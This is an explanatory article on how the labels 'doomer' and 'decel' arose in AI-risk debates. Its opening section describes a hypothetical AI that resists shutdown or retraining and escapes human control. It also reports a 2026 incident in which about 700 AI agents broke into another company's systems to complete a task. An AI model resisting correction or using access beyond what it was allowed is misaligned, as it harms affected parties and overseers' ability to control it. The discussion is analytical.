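# "Doomer" and "decel": how two insults for AI safety advocates arose and spread

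## The dispute over AI risk and the groups in it

"Doomer" and "decel" are mostly hostile labels for people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or want its development to slow down. A "doomer" is someone seen as expecting catastrophe, which in arguments about AI means a person who takes human extinction from AI seriously. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", accuses someone of wanting to slow technology, usually AI. People who feared oil shortages and climate collapse used "doomer" before it entered the AI debate. "Decel" spread through effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that took its name in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Investors, journalists and people in American politics later picked up both words. The people given these labels disagree a good deal about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do, so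 whether a label fits depends on what the person believes.

### The argument that AI could end humanity

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Writers differ on what counts as comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to keep the term for extinction, because most public debate is about extinction. They also found both advocates and critics using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

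People could use AI to cause human extinction. For example, a small group might use an AI system to design a pathogen that the group could not have designed alone. Extinction could also result from people losing control of an AI system. Most of the quarrel over "doomers" is about loss of control, and the argument for this risk, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, goes roughly like this.

A company builds a very capable system and trains it to pursue an objective that does not quite match what the company wanted, because nobody can write down everything people care about. The usual comparison is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system can reach almost any objective more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps that objective unchanged, so a system that plans well will tend to protect itself and its goal. This tendency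 is called instrumental convergence. When the company notices the mismatch and tries to shut the system down or retrain it, the system resists. If by then it is much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weak points in software, the company fails, and humanity's future depends on an objective nobody intended. Many versions add that the system may improve its own abilities, with each improvement making the next one easier, so that it quickly pulls ahead of its makers. The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious.

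Sceptics dispute different steps. Some doubt that a machine would have drives of its own, and others think people could simply switch it off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate the statement that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. Academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, but the safety researchers' average comes from about ten people, less than a tenth of the sample. Field sorts the answers into two outlooks, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

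Other critics ask how even hostile software would kill 8.3 billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a dangerous virus to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a claim nobody can prove or disprove resembles a religious argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building superhuman AI, suggested that a self-improving system might make its own organisms in an automated laboratory. He considers extinction the most likely outcome.

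In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave this as an example of what "AI doomers" have long feared. Their argument starts with AI systems acting in ways their makers did not intend, as these agents did. The episode is weak evidence for the argument's last step, in which nobody can intervene, because OpenAI's staff still could.

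### What P(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term uses the notation of probability theory, in which P(x) is the probability of x. Users of the web forum LessWrong coined it, apparently in a 2009 comment. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and scientists such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about AI.

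Estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes estimates of 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, puts the figure at effectively zero. None of these figures is based on measurement. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also told the BBC, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

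The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. The research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked more broadly in its 2023 questionnaire about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reproduces the questions. One version set no deadline, another allowed 100 years, and another asked only about catastrophes that follow from people's inability to control AI, so a careful respondent could give a different number for each.

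AI Impacts held its latest poll in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), gave the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He left out the outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, a small slip that makes the researchers sound more pessimistic than they are.

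Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about one in ten replied. It suspects that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question. People who attend an event about AI extinction are presumably already worried about it.

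### What each group wants

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. Its researchers generally ask governments to require tests of powerful models and to fund research on controlling them. In Field's survey, most of them wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) "eventually, but not soon". The survey defined AGI as a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares take a much more extreme position. Their book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries that break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres.

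In 2009, Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better and who call themselves rationalists. The forum has no policy programme, but many of its regulars want governments and companies to treat AI catastrophe as a serious prospect. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. Effective altruists who work on AI want governments to prioritize preventing catastrophe over deploying AI quickly. Others in the movement donate to global health or farm animal causes and may have no view on AI. The three groups overlap heavily, which helps explain why opponents treat them as one.

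AI ethics critics are scholars and writers who stress present harms of AI, such as bias and exploitation, and mostly doubt extinction scenarios. They want regulators to address the harm companies' systems already do, including discrimination, false information and the loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher in this group, has called the extinction warnings a diversion by people who put large sums into AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues examine this "distraction argument" and find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rush of money into AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

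Safety researchers treat AI risk as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). The paper nevertheless reports broad support in both communities for the research moratorium that campaigners proposed in 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose work *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises, found that relations vary from person to person, ranging from "radical confrontation" to "critical bridging".

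Accelerationists want few rules. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, describes them as trusting markets and further invention to solve the problems that AI brings. Doubting that AI will cause human extinction does not by itself make someone an accelerationist. LeCun thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown, and TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI".

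### Possible, likely, and too fast

The labels conflate three claims: that an AI catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, and that AI development should slow. "Doomer" implies that someone thinks catastrophe is likely, and "decel" implies that they want to slow development. But people can apply either word to someone who has said only that catastrophe is possible.

Ines, a hypothetical manager of a hospital's computer systems, has read the loss-of-control argument and finds no step in it absurd, so she agrees that catastrophe is possible. She puts its probability at 1 per cent because she expects companies to encounter badly behaved systems while those systems are still weak, and to learn from them. She also wants medical AI sooner, since patients die waiting for diagnoses that software could speed up. She has made no logical error, and she can support more safety research without wanting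 AI development to slow down.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 per cent may still oppose a slowdown in AI development if she believes that careful companies would obey it and careless ones would not. Someone else might want a slowdown to protect people's jobs and never think about extinction.

The claims are related. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected 83 million deaths, so someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can want to slow down for that reason alone. Ines can reply that this calculation leaves out the harm from delay, and that it gives a reason to slow down only if doing so would lower the 1 per cent. She and a worried safety researcher then have a real disagreement about the effects of a policy, which neither label describes.

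AI researchers divide along similar lines. In the latest AI Impacts poll, 51 per cent gave human extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. Asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. A much larger share, 72 per cent, favoured more safety research. In another study, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. An article in Portfolio argues that these results are compatible, since someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more from day to day about other things.

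In Field's survey, 77 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, which looks like a mixed view.

A newer poll leans more towards caution. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. Nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good. A comparison with the December 2024 answers would be unreliable, because the sample is small and Cybernews asked its questions a few weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning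 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The heads of AI companies are the oddest case because they see catastrophe as a real possibility but think AI should be built anyway, a combination that neither "doomer" nor "decel" describes. In interviews, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent, while staying "firmly on the path of unabated AI development", in the words of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That description predates the 2026 calls from within the industry for a slower pace, but it still fits this combination of beliefs.

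### Names that people choose and names that others give them

Effective altruists chose their own name, and so did the effective accelerationists, who parodied it. Groups that name themselves usually have some text or programme, and people can join or leave them. "Doomer" and "decel" are mostly labels that people apply to others. The speaker decides whom the label covers, and those people may have little in common beyond having said something about AI that the speaker dislikes. A question such as "what do the doomers want?" therefore cannot be answered until the speaker explains whom the word refers to.

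A name that outsiders give a group is not necessarily an insult. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says it uses the terms "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience. "Doomer" is harder to classify. Field lists it, along with "accelerationist", as name-calling, but a month after Field's paper, the *PRISM* paper used "Doomers" as a category in its typology, with no sign of mockery. "Accelerationist" can be an insult or a proud self-description, depending on who uses it.

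To reclaim an insult is to adopt it as one's own name so that it no longer hurts. "Suffragette" is the classic English example. A *Daily Mail* journalist coined it in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, who adopted it and later put it on the front of their newspaper. A word is reclaimed only when enough of the people it targets deliberately use it for themselves that it no longer works as an insult when opponents say it. Someone who tells an interviewer "I suppose I'm a doomer" may be reclaiming the word or only using it as shorthand, and a reader often needs the rest of the interview to know which.

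## How "doomer" passed from peak oil and climate to AI

People called themselves doomers online as early as 2006, about sixteen years before the word appeared in arguments about AI. In the meantime, users of an image board turned the doomer into a cartoon of a hopeless young man, and a climate scientist attacked "doomist" writers for encouraging people to give up. The AI sense mixes all of these meanings, which is one reason people often mean different things by the word.

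### Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. In the 2000s, people who feared that this would bring down industrial civilisation gathered on web forums, and some of them called themselves "doomers". One of the fullest accounts is Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), in which a contributor writing as Doctor Doom described finding Life After the Oil Crash, a website run by Matt Savinar, after some thirty years of milder worry about energy.

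As Doctor Doom retold it, Savinar argued that oil production would decline long before the oil ran out, leaving too little to run existing technology. Replacing oil would take energy that the shrinking supply could not provide, and the alternatives could not power civilisation at its current level anyway. Because modern farming depends on fossil fuels, billions of people would starve or die in wars over what remained. Doctor Doom wrote, "I became a doomer".

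On the forums he found fatalists, who thought nothing could be done, and "powerdowners", who had a plan for winding civilisation down to a sustainable level and seemed to look forward to the farming society that would follow. Both were sure that modern life would end, and that certainty eventually put him off. He noticed that Europeans used roughly half as much oil per person as Americans without any collapse, and that no single energy source had to replace oil if several together could. By the end he called the doomer view a dogma and compared it to a doomsday cult whose prophets mostly cited one another. AI sceptics later made much the same complaint about people who warn of extinction.

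Newspapers began covering doomers a little later. In March 2008, Canada's *Globe and Mail* reported on Paul Chefurka, a self-described doomer whose website urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes for the collapse and consider not having children. It also quoted Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, whose survival advice to fellow doomers included keeping a positive attitude. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) relayed a *Toronto Star* report about two people preparing for life without oil. The report named Savinar and the writer James Howard Kunstler as the doomers' "high priests". A hostile blog, Bountiful Energy (2010), described oil doomers as people who thought collapse "absolutely inevitable" and who hoarded food, practised survival skills and moved to the countryside.

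A peak-oil doomer confidently made a definite prediction. The word did not yet imply that the person had lost the will to do anything, and Chefurka and Lisle were both busy.

### The cartoon and the climate debate

In September 2018 an anonymous user of 4chan, an image board known for its cruel humour, posted a drawing called "Doomer" to its /r9k/ section. It was a version of Wojak, a simple line drawing of a sad-looking man that people redraw to represent different types of people. Users had begun naming these types by adding "-oomer" to a first letter or two, after "boomer", and they used the drawings to mock various groups. The Doomer was a man in his twenties who wore a dark beanie, smoked, and had "simply stopped trying". A "doomer girl" followed in January 2020, and women on other sites took her over from 4chan. "Doomer" playlists of slowed-down, gloomy rock became popular on YouTube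 during the Covid lockdowns.

The cartoon doomer might despair over climate change, oil or opioid addiction, and the particular cause hardly mattered. People on the peak-oil forums had argued about production curves and energy yields, but a 4chan user who called someone a doomer was describing a mood and a way of life, usually mockingly. People who learned the word from the cartoon will tend to hear "depressed young man" even when the speaker means a researcher who has estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe.

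Climate change brought the word to people who did not use image boards. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen published an essay in *The New Yorker* arguing that the world could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and "doomer" spread in the commentary on it. The essay was very popular in Facebook groups for people who expected near-term human extinction. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had gone further in a self-published paper, *Deep Adaptation*, claiming that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was unavoidable, so people should prepare to live with one. By March 2020, readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times, and the BBC was describing it as close to a manifesto for "climate doomers", many of whom used the name themselves.

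The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper pseudo-scientific nonsense and its outlook a new strain of "crypto-denialism". Mann, who thinks climate change is extremely serious, objected that people who believe all is lost will do as little about it as people who believe nothing is wrong. In this use of "doomer", both sides accept the danger, but the speaker wants more action and accuses the doomer of discouraging it.

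By the early 2020s, "doomer" had become a general insult. The economics blogger Noah Smith's *Don't be a doomer*, an undated Noahpinion essay looking back on the first two years of Covid, uses the word for people who made exaggerated claims about the disease and people who thought the climate could no longer be saved. Neither group was part of an organised movement. Smith defines a doomer as anybody who thinks the future will be worse than the evidence suggests.

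### The first uses about AI

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve, or even try very hard to solve, the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to pursue what people actually want), so people should work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Given the date, some readers hoped he was joking. A commenter who had checked the wording with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explained that the only jokes were the title and the last answer, which pretended that the rest of the post was a joke.

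Some readers who replied used the climate debate's vocabulary. One, who wanted to keep fighting whatever the odds, thought Yudkowsky's attitude would push people into "ineffective doomerism". Another was disappointed to see him "doomposting". A third defended him with a story about someone who spends years trying to build a time machine and refuses to admit that it won't work, because the stakes are "too high for doomerism to be entertained". This reader thought that people who face bad odds honestly can choose better projects.

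All three used the word roughly as Mann's side did in the climate debate, to criticise hopelessness among people who share a worry. None of them accused Yudkowsky of inventing the danger, and the one who complained of ineffective doomerism ended by promising to get to work.

The replies could be later than April 2022, since LessWrong allows comments on old posts, but spring 2022 is the most likely date because discussion of a popular post is usually heaviest in its first days. Someone may well have called an AI researcher a doomer before then, especially on Twitter, where old remarks are hard to find. The thread also doesn't show that Yudkowsky's post launched the label. The post gave critics a very quotable example of pessimism from the best-known person in the field, but his readers already knew the word, and people elsewhere could have applied it to AI without having read him.

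Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, made another attempt to name the pessimists in his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*. He borrowed his terms from Judaism. In his account, "Orthodox" AI-riskers such as Yudkowsky worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them, and they expect it to go from harmless-looking to murderous within hours or days. "Reform" AI-riskers, among whom Aaronson counted himself, worry at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon. They expect a slow disaster, like climate change, that well-informed people see coming but fail to stop. Later that month, according to his blog archive, Aaronson posted a lecture that also covered the branches of the AI safety movement.

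Aaronson's post is weak evidence for the label's history because he did not use the word "doomer" in it. It does show that people inside the field wanted a name for its most pessimistic wing, and how hard that wing is to define. One commenter scored himself against Aaronson's eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Another said the list did not match the real groups, since many people who don't think humanity is doomed are still wary of campaigning in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who broadly accepted the Orthodox position, thought half of the eight points misdescribed it.

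One reader also objected to the naming itself. In the LessWrong discussion *scott aaronson on reform ai alignment*, the reader complained that Aaronson was creating "tribal signifiers" instead of helping people find out what was true, and that his terms encouraged readers to see AI safety as a religion. People on the same forum soon said similar things about "doomer".

By 2023 the meaning had shifted. After *Time* published Yudkowsky's article that year, a LessWrong commenter who thought he was wrong wrote, "I don't agree with doomerism", which implies that the word meant a belief about what AI will do rather than a mood. Critics outside the forum were using the word for an entire camp. Haldar's undated essay *AI doomers will doom us* responds to Yudkowsky's talk of air strikes on data centres, so it was written in 2023 or later. Haldar traced the camp to longtermism, the view that today's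 decisions should weigh future generations very heavily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Haldar called the movement's "bible", counts up to 10^58 possible future minds. Haldar worried that almost any suffering today looks acceptable next to a number that large.

He also argued that a ban on training powerful AI would require a police state. Inspectors would need access to every data centre and chip factory, and eventually to all computing, since someone might train a model on ordinary processors. He thought scientists could regulate themselves, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for their own work on recombinant DNA. His approval of such limits shows that not everyone who used "doomer" with hostility shared the accelerationists' wish for technology to advance as fast as possible.

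Haldar's doomers also differ from the cartoon's man in the beanie because they haven't stopped trying. Haldar describes them as wanting to inspect every computer and bomb the ones they can't inspect, which they would have no reason to demand if they thought extinction was certain.

### The case against the word

In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong called Ruby wrote a post asking people to stop saying "doomer". Ruby's main argument drew on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thought people argue badly about politics and religion because both become part of their identity. Ruby feared the same would happen with AI. Someone who believes something on the evidence can drop the belief when the evidence changes, but once everyone calls them a doomer, changing their mind means leaving a group, perhaps one that includes most of their friends. Other people become "not-doomers", and Ruby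 had also begun to hear "Foomer", presumably from "foom", the forum's word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Such labels make it easy to dismiss people without dealing with their arguments.

One commenter replied that people become tribal because social media shows everyone's posts to their own followers, and that dropping a word would make almost no difference. Ruby had partly conceded the point, admitting to having reacted to someone's P(doom) with surprise in a way that put pressure on them. Such pressure can arise without a label, but a label could make it worse, since calling someone a doomer assigns them to a side, which citing their estimate does not do. Neither Ruby nor the commenter had any evidence about how much the label matters.

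Another commenter thought Ruby was too generous to people who use the word. The commenter argued that anyone who says "doomer" wants to reduce an entire argument to a small insult and then ignore it, so the right response is to stop taking them seriously. Ruby disagreed because some people only want to describe a group, and those were the people the post might persuade.

Ruby's other main complaint was that outsiders had imposed the name. The people it described seemed much less likely to call themselves doomers than to be called doomers by others, and the word sounded like "boomer", which younger people were using to sneer at their elders. Ruby noted that the lack of self-described doomers might prove little, because people who all share a belief rarely need a word for it. Ruby also allowed that a group can adopt a hostile name, as the rationalists may have done with "Rats". A commenter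 said this sometimes happened with "doomer" too, usually in answer to someone who had used it as an insult first.

One commenter replied that people at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research, said "doomer" quite often. The commenter said they frequently used it to refer to a real cluster of views, without meaning it as an insult. Someone who knew the word only from Twitter was surprised, having seen it mostly from people who dismissed the risk. Ruby answered that the intended audience was people who wished the safety community well and had picked up the word as it spread. Ruby had heard that another LessWrong regular had recently used it too.

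This only partly weakens the complaint about outsiders. Staff at Constellation and Open Philanthropy worked on AI risk themselves, so they were hardly outsiders in the way a hostile investor is. But if they used "doomer" for the most pessimistic people, many of them were still naming a group they did not belong to. Yudkowsky and his colleagues could reasonably feel that others had chosen the name for them, even when those others were friends who worked nearby.

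### Three answers at a party

Before writing the post, Ruby took "doomer" to mean roughly a person whose P(doom) was above 80 per cent. When Ruby asked guests at a party, some thought a doomer was anyone who worried about AI and considered it a major problem, even at a P(doom) of 5 per cent. Others thought the word meant the researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Evan Hubinger.

These definitions cover quite different people. Yudkowsky is a doomer under all of them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, is a doomer if worry is enough, but he is far below 80 per cent and has no connection to MIRI's circle. Hubinger is on the MIRI list by name, but his published estimate is only a lower bound, so he may or may not meet the 80 per cent threshold. If worry at 5 per cent is enough, the typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts poll may also be a doomer, as may the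 heads of several AI companies.

None of the guests' definitions required a doomer to believe that catastrophe was certain or that trying to prevent it was pointless. Those beliefs marked a fatalist on the peak-oil forums and a doomer in the climate debate, but very few people hold them about AI. Even Yudkowsky, who comes closest, wants governments to act. A reader who knows the word from the climate debate will therefore assume that AI doomers have given up, when many of them are campaigning.

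Whether someone is called a doomer can also depend on the policy they favour. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader wanted to reserve "AI doomer" for people who think humanity will go extinct unless governments ban AI, but suspected that actual usage was looser. Many AI enthusiasts are libertarians, the reader argued, and might see even modest regulation as doomerism, much as some people call zoning laws tyranny. By that standard, a person who asks only for AI-generated decisions to be explainable could be a doomer without believing that AI will kill anyone.

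Ruby proposed saying what one means, for example "people who assign 80+% to doom". Ruby thought the length of such phrases might be useful, since it makes talking about people slightly harder than talking about arguments. For those who insisted on something short, Ruby suggested "AI pessimist", or "AI concerned" for people who think the risk is high enough to worry about.

A commenter objected that "AI pessimist" would also describe AI ethics critics such as Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are scathing about extinction warnings, and that giving them the same name as Yudkowsky would add to the confusion. Another commenter thought the term left out too much. By "doomer", this person meant someone who had a high P(doom), expected AI to have little effect on the world until it was suddenly very dangerous, and thought powerful systems would behave as highly rational agents. "AI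 pessimist" covers only the first of those beliefs. The same commenter suggested "MIRI-style pessimist", which Ruby liked.

The bluntest reply came from a commenter outside the movement, who wrote that its members were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so people were bound to talk about them and would need a name. According to the commenter, "AI safety" had been available until Yudkowsky began pushing "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which had not caught on. That left critics to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one. The commenter chose the rude one, but promised to switch if the movement settled on a name for itself. This is a fair point, and it weakens the idea that everyone who says "doomer" means to insult. But it does not explain why "doomer" caught on rather than another name, such as "MIRI", which was short and already in use for the people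 at the centre, though it would not have covered Hinton.

Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI employee, later tried to replace "doomer" with a scale. People with a P(doom) below 2 per cent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20 per cent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 per cent "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80 per cent "AGI-grim". Hinton would be AGI-wary and Yudkowsky AGI-grim. Bensinger offered separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI. The bands look more exact than the estimates behind them, since rewording the question can move someone from one band to another. None of the substitutes has become common.

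### Accelerationists and insiders

The word "doomer" was in use well before effective accelerationism got its name in 2022. Peak-oil forum users were using it by 2006, 4chan users had drawn a doomer character by 2018, and the BBC was writing about climate doomers in March 2020. It is still unclear whether an accelerationist was the first to apply the word to someone worried about AI. The earliest examples that can be dated even approximately come from LessWrong users who accepted the danger but disliked the despair. The Berkeley use also came from people worried about AI, and was probably influenced by LessWrong's term "P(doom)", since a doomer is easily understood as someone whose P(doom) is high.

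This evidence favours insiders because LessWrong keeps its old threads in order and anyone can read them, whereas much of the accelerationists' talk took place on Twitter and in live audio conversations, where an early use could easily have disappeared. The accelerationists have a stronger claim to the word's scornful tone. Ruby found plenty of scorn on Twitter, and by 2023 newcomers were more likely to see the word used as an insult there than to hear it as shorthand in a Berkeley office.

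## How effective accelerationists made "decel" an insult, 2022–2023

Effective accelerationism grew out of conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. One founder, who posted as bayeslord, later recalled talking at three or four in the morning with five, ten or perhaps twenty people listening. Another posted as Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In March 2023, both described these conversations in a Space with the investor Marc Andreessen. An unnamed note-taker's transcript of that Space, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* on diyhpl.us, is the best evidence of how the founders talked about their opponents.

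"We started ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety," Beff said, and on a "hallmonitor complex" of people who wanted to control everyone else's lives. (A hall monitor is an American pupil who reports others for being out of class.) Effective altruism was popular, so the group decided to troll it, and a friend whom Beff called Zesty came up with the movement's name. By this account, the founders were mocking safety advocates before they had a name or a programme.

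In May 2022, four pseudonymous writers, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published the newsletter that contains the earliest known reference to effective accelerationism (e/acc). @BasedBeffJezos announced it on Twitter that month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

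The founders wrote little to clear this up. According to bayeslord, they were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they published some principles and let sympathetic readers work out the rest. The vagueness helped by giving critics less to attack, and short insults suited this way of working.

In the same conversation, Beff also said he started e/acc to cheer up talented friends who had become depressed about the future, and he described it as a revolt by engineers stifled by bureaucracy at big companies. In the blurb for a podcast interview with Verdon, the investor Joe Lonsdale calls e/acc a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". These accounts are compatible, but e/acc began partly as a joke and may have acquired some of its purposes later.

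### Why the founders objected to slowing down

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that starts with thermodynamics and ends with intelligence spreading to the stars. The insult "decel" depends on only one of those points, the claim that markets learn.

In their account, companies compete for resources, and money flows to those that find something useful to do. They therefore see capitalism as a kind of intelligence that adapts to new circumstances without anyone directing it. A government that tries to steer this process works from a model far simpler than the economy. Information degrades on its way up to officials, and if the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system fails.

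Jezos and bayeslord also appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 4 per cent. The average growth rate starts at 3 per cent and rises slowly as the faster firms come to make up more of the industry. If half the firms don't grow at all and half grow by 6 per cent, the average also starts at 3 per cent but at first rises nine times as fast. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society that wants to improve quickly should allow many different experiments, including bad ones. They argue that regulators tend to suppress variety because similar firms are easier to control, and that this slows everyone down.

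Fisher's theorem assumes that less fit groups shrink while the rest of the population survives. People who fear losing control of AI are worried about a failure that nobody survives, which would leave no population to improve. At the Space, Beff acknowledged that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he did not discuss extinction. The theorem can't settle whether governments should try to prevent it, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

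The *Notes*, their main written statement in the summer of 2022, contain neither "decel" nor "doomer". Jezos and bayeslord call their opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" and, elsewhere, "anti-AGI factions of EA". They may already have been saying "decel" aloud.

### Nick Land and the earlier decelerationists

The "accelerationism" in the movement's name comes from a much older body of philosophy. Its best-known exponent is Nick Land, a British philosopher who later moved to the far right. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process, like a heater whose thermostat turns it up as the room gets hotter. It calls humanity only the "temporary host" of this process. Land also notes that the critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" to attack the idea,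 so "accelerationist" began as an opponent's label too.

The *Notes* credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but the founders reject his bleakness. At the Space, Andreessen tried to summarise Land's theory and described humanity as the slaves of a machine with its own goals. When the discussion returned to e/acc, he said of capitalism, "It's actually good." Older accelerationists were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by one of them, dismisses e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism". The post quotes Garry Tan, the head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, who had called himself a moderate Democrat while defending e/acc. Ali Breland, in *merchants of death*, traces e/acc to Land but says its current supporters keep their distance from him.

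In *Re-accelerationism*, a post from his blog of the 2010s, Land writes of a "decelerator" that slows capitalism, draining momentum from the economy and using it to grow. He means the progressive institutions he calls "the Cathedral", rather than a person. Beff later said something similar about decels, who he thought needed slowness in order to gain power. Beff may have taken the idea from Land, but the *Notes* credit Land only with the point about intelligence, and an opponent of regulation could easily reach the same idea alone.

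Other writers applied "decelerationist" to people years before e/acc existed. Wiktionary's entry for *decelerationist* quotes Jason M. Adams, who in a 2014 book about the Occupy movement used the word for followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale. They wanted to slow technology and the economy through local democracy. Adams used the word descriptively, but the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner was already using it with scorn in a 2022 book on transhumanism, where he wrote that decelerationists dream of everyone making pottery in Tuscany.

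*decapitalism left scarcity and the state*, an undated essay in the art magazine Fillip, criticises accelerationism from the left and complains about the insults that accelerationists direct at "enemies of acceleration". It also disowns any "drab decelerationist program". Some critics evidently found the word unattractive even before anyone shortened it to "decel".

The effective accelerationists popularised "decel", a short form of "decelerationist", and applied it to people who worried about AI. The longer word already existed and was sometimes used with contempt. It had usually described people such as Schumacher's followers, who disliked the pace of modern life in general, whereas many AI safety researchers like technology and fear one kind of it. Wiktionary treats "decel" as an informal synonym of "decelerationist", which obscures this change in whom the word usually described.

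### The conversation of March 2023

The Space took place on 3 March 2023. One speaker mentions that a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) had appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent that day, which fits the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Andreessen appears under his Twitter handle, pmarca. The speaker the note-taker calls "Amjad" is almost certainly Amjad Masad, head of the programming company Replit, since he describes Replit's AI as something "we" had programmed.

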